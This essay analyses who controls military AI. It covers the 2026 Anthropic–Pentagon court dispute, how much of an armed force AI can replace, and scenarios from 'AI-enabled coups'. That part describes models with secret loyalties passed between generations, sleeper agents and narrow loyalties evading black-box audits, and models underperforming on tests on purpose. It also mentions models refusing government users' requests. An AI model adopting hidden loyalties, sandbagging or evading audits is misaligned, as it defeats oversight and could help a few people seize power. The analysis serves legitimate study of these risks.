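Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" its function. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two separate cases.

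It won the first on 27 August. Lin struck down the designation under the older law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's friendly email and the government's interest in Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, helped persuade her that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos in April.

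In the second case, by contrast, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic responded with a second petition, which Foretek (2026) described as protective in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The court joined this petition to the first.

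On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case number 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

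The majority read the 2018 law broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. The majority also answered the point that Anthropic could not access the military's copy of Claude. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", so it would need newer versions, and Anthropic would shape the behaviour of each one through training.

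Anthropic loses technical control of a model on delivery, but regains some with each upgrade. An army could prevent that by keeping its old model, but it would then fall behind any enemy that kept upgrading.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Courts often interpret a vague term in a list by the words around it, and "otherwise manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson concluded that Congress had meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and being legally treated as a national security threat.

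She seems right about the incentive, whatever Congress meant. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Commanders have good reason to fear that. But the majority's reading does not clearly distinguish such a shutdown from an AI refusing a user's order to fire on a peaceful crowd. A company that trained its model to refuse such an order might give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it.

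The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the older law, since "an adversary" is narrower than "any person". The courts do disagree about officials' motives. Lin thought they were punishing Anthropic for its opinions, while the majority thought they were reacting to its refusal to accept a contract term. Lin was also judging the president's ban and the order to contractors. Both went much further than the exclusion the appeals court reviewed, and they came with a good deal of abuse.

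For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in their other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

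### What other suppliers agreed to

After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. Elon Musk's company xAI quickly agreed to provide its model, Grok, with no restrictions, according to the legal publication Lawfare. OpenAI announced its own deal within about a day of the government's move against Anthropic. OpenAI publicly claimed red lines similar to Anthropic's, against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and added one against high-stakes automated decisions.

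OpenAI's published contract language is looser than that. It restricts autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Lawfare points out that this makes the main safeguard a Pentagon directive, which Hegseth can rewrite. The surveillance clause rules out only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which seems to allow monitoring with a few constraints. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He is not a neutral judge of a competitor, but the published wording gives his criticism some support.

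Much like General Xu in Beijing, Anthropic refused, and the authorities found others who would comply. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities. One company's refusal can limit a government only if every other company with a comparable model also refuses, and each has a strong commercial reason not to.

By September 2026, replacing Claude had taken the Pentagon more than six months, even though it had several other willing suppliers. In early March its chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. On 11 September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work, although officials had fast-tracked the migration.

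That is a long time in a war, but short compared with the life of most weapons programmes. It suggests that the Pentagon depends heavily on having an AI supplier, but much less on which company it is. Changing supplier also does little about the unpredictability that worried the judges. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description also fits the models that were about to replace it.

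### The White House accord

Governments can also ask companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

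None of this gives the government a model or the right to direct one. If officials get to see what the auditors find, they could learn more about what the companies have built, which they need to know before they can use their other powers. The commitments may also be less voluntary than they sound, because by the time the companies signed, they had seen the government use an export order and two procurement laws against Anthropic in a single year.

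### Who holds what

Control of advanced AI is really several kinds of control, and in the United States different people hold them:

| Kind of control | AI companies | The president and appointees | Military officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Own their models and can sue | Can restrict exports and exclude suppliers, subject to the courts | Must obey lawful orders and have no authority over the companies |
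| Contractual | Can limit use or refuse to sell | Can insist on terms and change supplier | Work under terms that civilians negotiate |
| Technical | Train each model and influence what it will refuse | Can reject a model, but rely on others to build one | Can test models and decide how to use them |
| Physical | Have the newest models before anyone outside | Could send people to seize a data centre | Run delivered copies, often with contractors' help |

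On this evidence, a company would have advanced AI first. Anthropic had Mythos before it briefed officials about it, and a company will presumably also have the next model before anyone in government can use it. A president could then restrict or perhaps seize the model, if he knew about it and had time to act. It is much less certain that he could use it well without the company's staff.

Generals would probably be the last to control advanced AI. Civilians on both sides conducted the Anthropic dispute, and the senior officers who took a public position in court were retired and supported the company. But serving officers and their contractors have the copies that run on military networks. Lin found it reassuring that Anthropic could not switch those copies off, because that meant it could not sabotage an operation. Anthropic also could not stop a president from using a copy against the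 country's own citizens, and the people best placed to do so would be the officers and technicians running it.

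## How much of an armed force can AI replace so far?

Officers and technicians can stop a president from misusing military AI only as long as the machines can't operate without them. How many people are required depends on the job. An armed force has to find the enemy, choose targets, fire at them, command its own units, supply them, repair their equipment and hold ground. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work of finding and choosing targets, but hardly any of the repairs.

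### Finding targets and firing at them

Finding and choosing targets suits AI because it consists mostly of sorting through data. The Pentagon's main software for this, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to pick out possible targets. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, senior commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that once took hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

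Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and civilians who message a chatbot, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Civilians would probably send fewer of those messages to a government they disliked.

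Firing has also changed a great deal, but the changes have removed far fewer people. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but an attack by a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, typically takes three to six people. The crew includes the pilot, someone who watches for jamming, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack, and any of them can refuse.

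Most drones also need a constant link to their operators, and crash or drift off course without it. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine, but CSIS finds that nobody has fielded a drone that plans its route, finds its target and attacks by itself. Russia's V2U has come closest. The same CSIS paper later claims that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which seems to contradict this. The more cautious statement is probably right, since *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) also finds that drones still need a lot of pilot involvement.

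Machines have long had more independence in air defence. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that automated air defences date from at least the 1980s. Once a warship's crew switches on the automatic mode, the system can shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, partly because of faults in automated tracking and identification that Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Automating air defence has done little to free rulers from the restraint that soldiers impose, because hardly any soldier would refuse to shoot down an incoming missile.

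A few people can also launch many weapons at fixed targets. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. These drones mostly fly to coordinates someone entered beforehand. They can wreck a power station but cannot search a flat or arrest a protester.

### Supplies, repairs and holding ground

Automation has made much less progress with the work of drivers, mechanics and infantry. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) lists self-driving supply convoys, cargo drones and robotic sentries with cameras and acoustic sensors, but most of these are still goals. In Ukraine, robots already carry supplies, evacuate wounded soldiers and lay and clear mines, though people usually steer them by remote control.

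Repair is particularly hard for machines because breakdowns differ and often happen in awkward places, and field workshops are far less orderly than production lines. A repair also takes many steps. If a robot succeeded at each of ten steps 96 percent of the time and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish the job only 66 percent of the time. An army whose mechanics walked out would soon run short of working vehicles and drones, however good its software was.

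Holding ground still takes infantry. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, but people steered the machines remotely. A force occupying a town must search buildings, staff checkpoints and deal with the residents, often for months, and no army has yet done that with machines alone.

### Why armies have so many commanders

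Scharre attributes military hierarchy to the limits of human attention. One commander could not give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies divide them into squads, platoons, companies and battalions. He compares this to team sports, many of which have about five to a dozen players a side. Football with 100 players a side and 50 balls would need a completely different kind of organisation.

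Suppose each commander can direct eight subordinates. An army of 10,000 soldiers then needs 1,250 commanders to lead them, 157 to direct those 1,250, 20 above them, then 3, and finally 1 at the top. That makes 1,431 commanders in five layers. If each commander could direct more subordinates, the number would fall quickly:

| Subordinates per commander | Layers of command | Commanders for a force of 10,000 |
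|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1,431 |
| 100 | 2 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the number of subordinates per commander from 8 to 100 would remove 93 percent of commanders, so most of the reduction comes long before one person can control the whole force.

An order can stop at any of these layers. In the five-layer army, an order from the top passes through four more commanders before it reaches a soldier. If those four commanders and the soldier each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the soldier would carry out the order 59 percent of the time. The three commanders just below the top each lead about 3,300 soldiers, so a refusal by one of them could keep a third of the army in barracks. If the top commander controlled 10,000 machines directly, nobody in between could refuse.

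Real officers watch each other, so their refusals are not independent. A ruler can replace an officer who refuses, as the Chinese leadership replaced General Xu in 1989, but only if someone else will take the job.

Scharre said in an interview that swarms of machines could eventually coordinate themselves, with people acting more like coaches on the sidelines, though this might take several decades. At the time, most drones in Ukraine were not cooperating with each other at all.

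Headquarters staffs may shrink much sooner. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* proposes replacing the large American staffs, whose structure goes back to Napoleon's time, with smaller ones that rely on AI. It argues that large staffs are slow and that China plans to disrupt them with cyberattacks and long-range strikes. A democracy that cut its staffs for these military reasons could also remove many of the people who might question an order, even if no one intended that.

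The rules for autonomous weapons may not cover software that replaces commanders. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines these weapons by what they can do rather than what they are made of. CSIS complains in Defining Autonomy that people still apply this definition to drones and munitions and overlook the software that directs them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the rules every year. CSIS wants the new version to cover any software that can choose targets and order attacks by itself, which seems sensible because that software would be doing the commanders' work.

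### When approval becomes a formality

Militaries often respond to such worries by promising that a person will approve each attack. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that this may not be enough, because AI also shortens the time anyone has to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

Suppose 20 people each spend ten hours a day checking targets that software has proposed. If it proposes 200 a day, a checker can spend an hour on each, but if it proposes 10,000, only 72 seconds. A person still approves every attack in the second case, but has little time to find out whether a building is a barracks or a school.

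People also tend to rely on machines more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion and can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

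Horowitz and Kahn looked for both mistakes in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

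People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course might therefore make some officers more confident in AI but no better at spotting its errors.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the rounds in which they received advice, and the public did so in 23 percent. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

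In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, but members of the public still followed wrong advice in 9 percent of 1,592 rounds. That total includes rounds in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that people followed was higher than 9 percent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may have made the cadets more careful. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the difference may have little to do with how the two groups see AI.

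The experiment probably also understates the problem in a real headquarters. Its advice was wrong about half the time, and an army would presumably use only a more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. An officer who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row probably won't check the next one carefully.

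Human judgement can still be a check on automated systems if people have some time and another source of information. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction.

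Commanders sometimes make the main decision long before any attack. Israel used software called Lavender to search for suspected militants in Gaza, and early reports described operators who had only seconds to check each result. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. If so, a few senior people made the main decision when they set that threshold. An operator who objected to one strike could do little about the thousands of others.

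### A command for robots

The United States plans to put its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Defence Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, and a four-star officer would lead it. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

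Normally the army, navy and other services buy equipment and train people, while combatant commands use them in operations. Hegseth wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to do some of both. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes "service-like authorities" that would move money and buying decisions closer to frontline units. Hegseth argues that Ukraine has done well by adapting quickly, and that soldiers and engineers can adapt this way only if they work together.

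The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops autonomous weapons. That is nearly 240 times what the group received before, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts.

A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set deadlines in a 30 November memo, which Vincent describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent points out that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities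 as necessary".

Critics are alarmed by how little supervision the command might have. In a hostile Intercept article, *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) describes the command's purchasing powers as designed to thwart oversight. Hegseth suggested testing weapons on the battlefield where feasible, and Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, objects to deploying untested autonomous weapons. A former Pentagon official told Turse to expect "a fiasco financially".

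These objections are mainly about waste and unreliable weapons. People concerned about a seizure of power might worry more that one headquarters would both buy robotic weapons and direct their use, particularly if Hegseth sets it up without Congress. For now, though, the plan would create more jobs for people, including new career paths for officers and enlisted personnel who specialise in robots. The Pentagon evidently does not expect the machines to operate without people.

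### Why adoption is slow

In an August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steckler, a former army aviation officer, examines eight bottlenecks in the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his example. Some of the obstacles he describes are institutional, because decades of military superiority have left the armed forces with entrenched habits and slow procedures. Others are industrial, because mass-producing the drones would require non-Chinese components that do not yet exist. Even with enough drones, the military would have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply chains to make full use of them.

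Using AI to choose targets faster is useful only if hitting them achieves something. Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran, but that this did not lead to strategic success or change how the United States fights.

Militaries still face strong pressure to automate. After an American F-15E went down over Iran on 2 April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. A drone would have had no crew to rescue. Competition adds to the pressure. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that made them faster but badly.

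Steckler expects that a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of the barriers. Automation would then speed up just when a government was least willing to consider who controls the machines. He would keep and modernise some barriers, such as testing and oversight, partly because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust.

He also notes that software is easier to build and spread than drones. Armies may therefore automate the work of staff officers well before the work of mechanics or infantry.

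### The people a ruler would still need

A ruler who tried to rely on machines in late 2026 would still need many people for most of an armed force's work:

| Function | People it still needs | What their refusal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and targeting | Small teams and the technicians who support them | Delay attacks until the ruler finds replacements |
| Firing | Several people for each short-range drone attack, but few for long-range strikes on fixed targets | Stop most short-range attacks |
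| Command | Officers at every level, with smaller staffs | Keep whole units from moving |
| Supply | Drivers, loaders and remote operators | Leave units without fuel or ammunition |
| Repair | Large numbers of mechanics and technicians | Put more and more machines out of action |
| Holding ground | Infantry and police in large numbers | Leave the ruler able to destroy a town but not to run it |

Supply, repair, holding ground and most drone attacks therefore still depend on the cooperation of many people. Targeting already depends on far fewer. Command still takes many officers, but that number could fall quickly as software improves.

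Having fewer senior officers to follow would make even the remaining soldiers less likely to refuse orders. Mechanics and infantry could still disobey, but in Manila it was senior commanders who made it safer for others to change sides. The coup against Nkrumah suggests that a plotter might also need far fewer machines than an occupying army does.

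## How could a few people use AI-run forces to take over a state?

If machines could drive supply lorries, repair drones and search houses, a ruler would no longer need mechanics and infantry, who can refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the most detailed account so far of how a small group might use AI to seize a country. They assume AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No army has such robots yet, so much of the argument is about forces that do not exist.

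They also estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of this AI. Each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800. If a copy also thought ten times as fast as a person, it could do 30 working days of thinking in one day. A plotter with that workforce would have little need to recruit planners, engineers or lawyers.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

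Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think three conditions would make coups much easier. One is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one person or small group over the law and institutions. A leader could bring this about without planning a coup. The American president is the lawful commander of the armed forces, so asking that military robots obey him would sound reasonable. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots would carry out some illegal orders.

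Deciding would not be easy. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law is, and a robot may know little about events except what its commanders tell it. Existing law may not settle the matter either. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson said that the American Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military but has no caveats for a robot army. He was not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president.

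A few people could also use AI-run forces to take over a state if the AI systems had a secret loyalty, meaning that they served someone other than the person or institution they appeared to serve. The head of an AI company would be in the best position to create such a loyalty. He could first replace his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, then tell those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on to its successors, some of which might eventually design or pilot an army's robots. A secret loyalty would be more flexible than an ordinary backdoor, which makes a model take a particular action when it meets a trigger, because a secretly loyal system would look for ways to help its real master even in situations nobody had planned for.

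Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could yet build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) has since reported that loyalties that activate only in narrow circumstances can escape detection by auditors who test a model purely from the outside.

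The remaining condition is exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the most capable AI. The cost of developing a leading model has been rising by about 2.5 times a year, which forces out smaller companies, and a government might merge the rest. AI that does AI research could also let the leading company extend its lead. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates this research. If that happened, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have AI as far beyond theirs as ChatGPT was beyond GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page.

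*AI-enabled coups* also lists trends in the other direction. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds every year, and more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020. Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own model on a leading model's outputs, but only if the owner lets them query it.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could use its own AI systems to accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. They expect companies to keep some of their most advanced systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems are in service, because AI that speeds up a company's own research may be worth more to it than AI it sells. The chief executive might demand a version with no safeguards or monitoring, perhaps on the grounds that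 it would make him more productive. Many employees have access to the newest models today because they need them for research, but they would no longer need that access if AI took over the research.

These conditions reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots past the legislature. A chief executive could use AI that openly obeys him to build secretly loyal models, and use his company's technical lead to hide their loyalties from auditors. A secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform on tests so that outsiders underestimate its abilities.

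### Why a small plot is easier to hide

With fewer people to recruit, a plotter also has fewer people who might talk. Suppose that each member of a plot keeps the secret with probability 0.98, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that nobody talks is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each member:

| People in the plot | Chance that all keep the secret |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
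| 50 | 36% |
| 200 | 2% |

For a plot of 200 to have an even chance of staying secret, each member would have to be about 99.7 percent reliable.

The table probably exaggerates the advantage of a small plot because it assumes that each member decides independently whether to reveal it. In real plots, people influence each other. Fear of the leader may keep them all quiet, or one order may disgust several of them at once. In the extreme case, where all 200 members were bound to make the same choice, the plot would stay secret 98 percent of the time, the same as a plot of one.

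The example also leaves out people who refuse to join and report the approach, outsiders who notice strange purchases, and the extra risk of a plot that lasts for years. It doesn't account for whether the authorities would believe a warning. It counts only people who know the plan in advance, and most of the 500 soldiers who toppled Nkrumah did not need to know it in advance.

A plot with five people and 10,000 AI workers stays secret only if none of the workers reports it. If the workers are all copies of one model, they would tend to make the same choice. The plotters might then need to be sure of only one model, but if they were wrong about it, all 10,000 copies could report them.

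### Four ways to take command of machines

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four military routes to a coup. The simplest is a command structure that favours one person. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators judge whether those instructions are legal. An army that removes the operators loses that check unless it builds another. A leader could also use AI to search for arguments that would get the machines to accept an order. A far-fetched legal loophole that human officers might not take seriously could work on a system trained to follow the letter of the law.

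If military AI were secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, that person could take over the machines it runs. Armies test what they buy, but someone could have tampered with the AI much earlier, inside the company that trained the underlying model. If one company were far ahead, competing defence contractors might all use its AI to design their weapons, and there might be nobody outside the company with the expertise to check it.

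A plotter could instead hack machines built to take orders from their proper commanders. He would need to control only some of them, because he could disable others. Breaking into so many systems at once would be more plausible if the same AI had designed most of them in a hurry, because they might share the same flaws. In one scenario, officials restrict the best hacking AI to a small group for security reasons. The group includes the president, who uses the AI against his own army when the legislature opposes him.

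The remaining military route is to build a private army quickly and in secret, which would work even if the state's army had not automated. Today this takes many people and a long time, so somebody would notice. If AI could design weapons and run the factories, far fewer people would need to know. A head of state or senior officer might abuse procurement rules to create a personal guard. A company might openly build an enormous civilian industry of factories and robots, and use it to make weapons only when the government tried to break it up.

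Governments might react too slowly to stop this, since big antitrust cases often take years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Still, a secret build-up is the least plausible route. A weapon can be designed secretly in a data centre, but making it takes a factory, which needs land, electricity and raw materials, and people would probably have to build the first automated factories.

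All four routes become easier if a plotter needs only a small force. *AI-enabled coups* points out that just ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Its example from Gabon is less convincing. About 150 soldiers removed President Léon M'Ba in 1964, but French troops restored him within days, so the coup failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. A larger force that chooses to intervene can quickly reverse a small force's coup.

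### Taking power with little force

AI could also help with ordinary coups and with backsliding. Davidson's main example of backsliding is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. A leader who takes this path has to outmanoeuvre judges, legislators and rival politicians for years. He also has to offer an ideology and some justification for each step, because he needs supporters.

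An AI adviser could help someone trying to take power plan campaigns, write propaganda and find weak points in the constitution. AI officials could then replace civil servants who objected. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that some experiments had found AI to be about as persuasive as the most persuasive people. He expected AI to become good at political strategy later, because politics gives poor feedback for training. It may take ten years to find out whether an alliance was a good idea, whereas a mathematical proof is either right or wrong.

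Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why the opposition couldn't use AI to stop a takeover. It could, if it had AI of similar quality. But Davidson pointed out that equally good advice would not let opponents install their own software on the government's robots or give their AI an official's legal powers. A judge with excellent AI legal advice, for example, would still need someone to enforce the ruling.

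### Who could use which route

The routes suit different people:

| Route | Who is best placed | What has to happen first | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command structure that favours one person | Head of state, or possibly a senior officer | Machines replace many soldiers | Legislators, courts and procurement officials who see it coming |
| Hidden loyalty | Head of an AI company | The army relies on that company's AI | An audit, perhaps years later |
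| Hacking | Whoever has far better hacking AI than the army's defenders | The army uses many connected autonomous weapons | Defenders who find the flaws first |
| Secret build-up | Head of a company with a large industry, or a leader who controls secret procurement | AI can run factories with few people | Anyone who notices the factories |
| Ordinary coup or backsliding | Officers for a coup, an elected leader for backsliding | Opponents lack comparable AI | People who refuse to carry out the steps |

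A president's advantage is that he can act openly. He can say that the commander-in-chief should command the robots, then defeat his critics one by one. A company head has the best AI by default but must hide its loyalty to him. Davidson notes that if somebody stored a copy of the model, a better test could expose the plot five years later.

Arms manufacturers have long had powerful weapons, but Davidson did not know of any that had used them to stage a coup. One reason he gave is that manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and those soldiers are loyal to the state. The other is that governments buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. A single company whose AI designed and operated most of an army's weapons would face neither obstacle.

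Officers seem worse placed to seize power than presidents or company heads, since they neither train the models nor choose the suppliers. The exception would be a general who directly commands a large automated force, and so would not need to spend the first hours of a coup persuading other officers.

### Why autocrats may want machine armies

Dictators have an extra reason to replace soldiers with machines, because soldiers are often the people most able to overthrow them. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that autonomous forces would make a regime less dependent on troops who might challenge it and give it more central control. They also expect Russia and China to automate because their working-age populations are shrinking and they fear falling behind the United States.

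This would ease the guardianship dilemma, because a ruler who commanded machines herself would not have to keep her army small for fear of her general. She would also have less need for rival security forces. The mutiny Vladimir Putin faced in June 2023 shows why this might appeal to a ruler. Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries, who had fought for Russia in Ukraine, set off towards Moscow and turned back only after a deal.

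The ruler would still have to trust whoever wrote and maintained the software. She might hire rival teams to watch each other, as dictators have done with their security agencies, but she would then have many of the same problems with engineers that she had with colonels. Hill and Gerras infer autocrats' motives from their incentives, and cite no evidence that Russian or Chinese leaders have automated anything in order to control their own armies. Their essay also urges the United States to lead in developing such weapons, which is easier to argue for if America's rivals are certain to want them.

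Davidson still thinks autocracies are at particular risk, since their leaders have already removed most of the checks that a democratic leader would have to overcome. He told AXRP that he sometimes felt a bit hopeless about preventing it. Democracies might follow more slowly. He told 80,000 Hours that countries have needed healthy and empowered citizens in order to compete with other countries, and that AI could end that need.

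### Would cautious armies allow it?

Armies have good reasons not to buy robots that one person could turn against the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that armies will be cautious and test these systems carefully. But they expect competition to make armies less cautious, especially in a crisis, when the risk of a coup might seem theoretical compared with the threat from the enemy. American officials have already made the competitive argument. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

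The events of 2026 support both sides. Hegseth's demand that AI companies allow any lawful use of their models is roughly how one might expect singular loyalty to begin, because a leader with legitimate authority pressed suppliers to drop their limits and gave ordinary military reasons. But he asked for lawful use, which is very different from asking for AI that puts the president above the law. And although the Pentagon wants to spend heavily on autonomous weapons, it is still far from having an army that could operate without people.

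### Several suppliers would have to fail together

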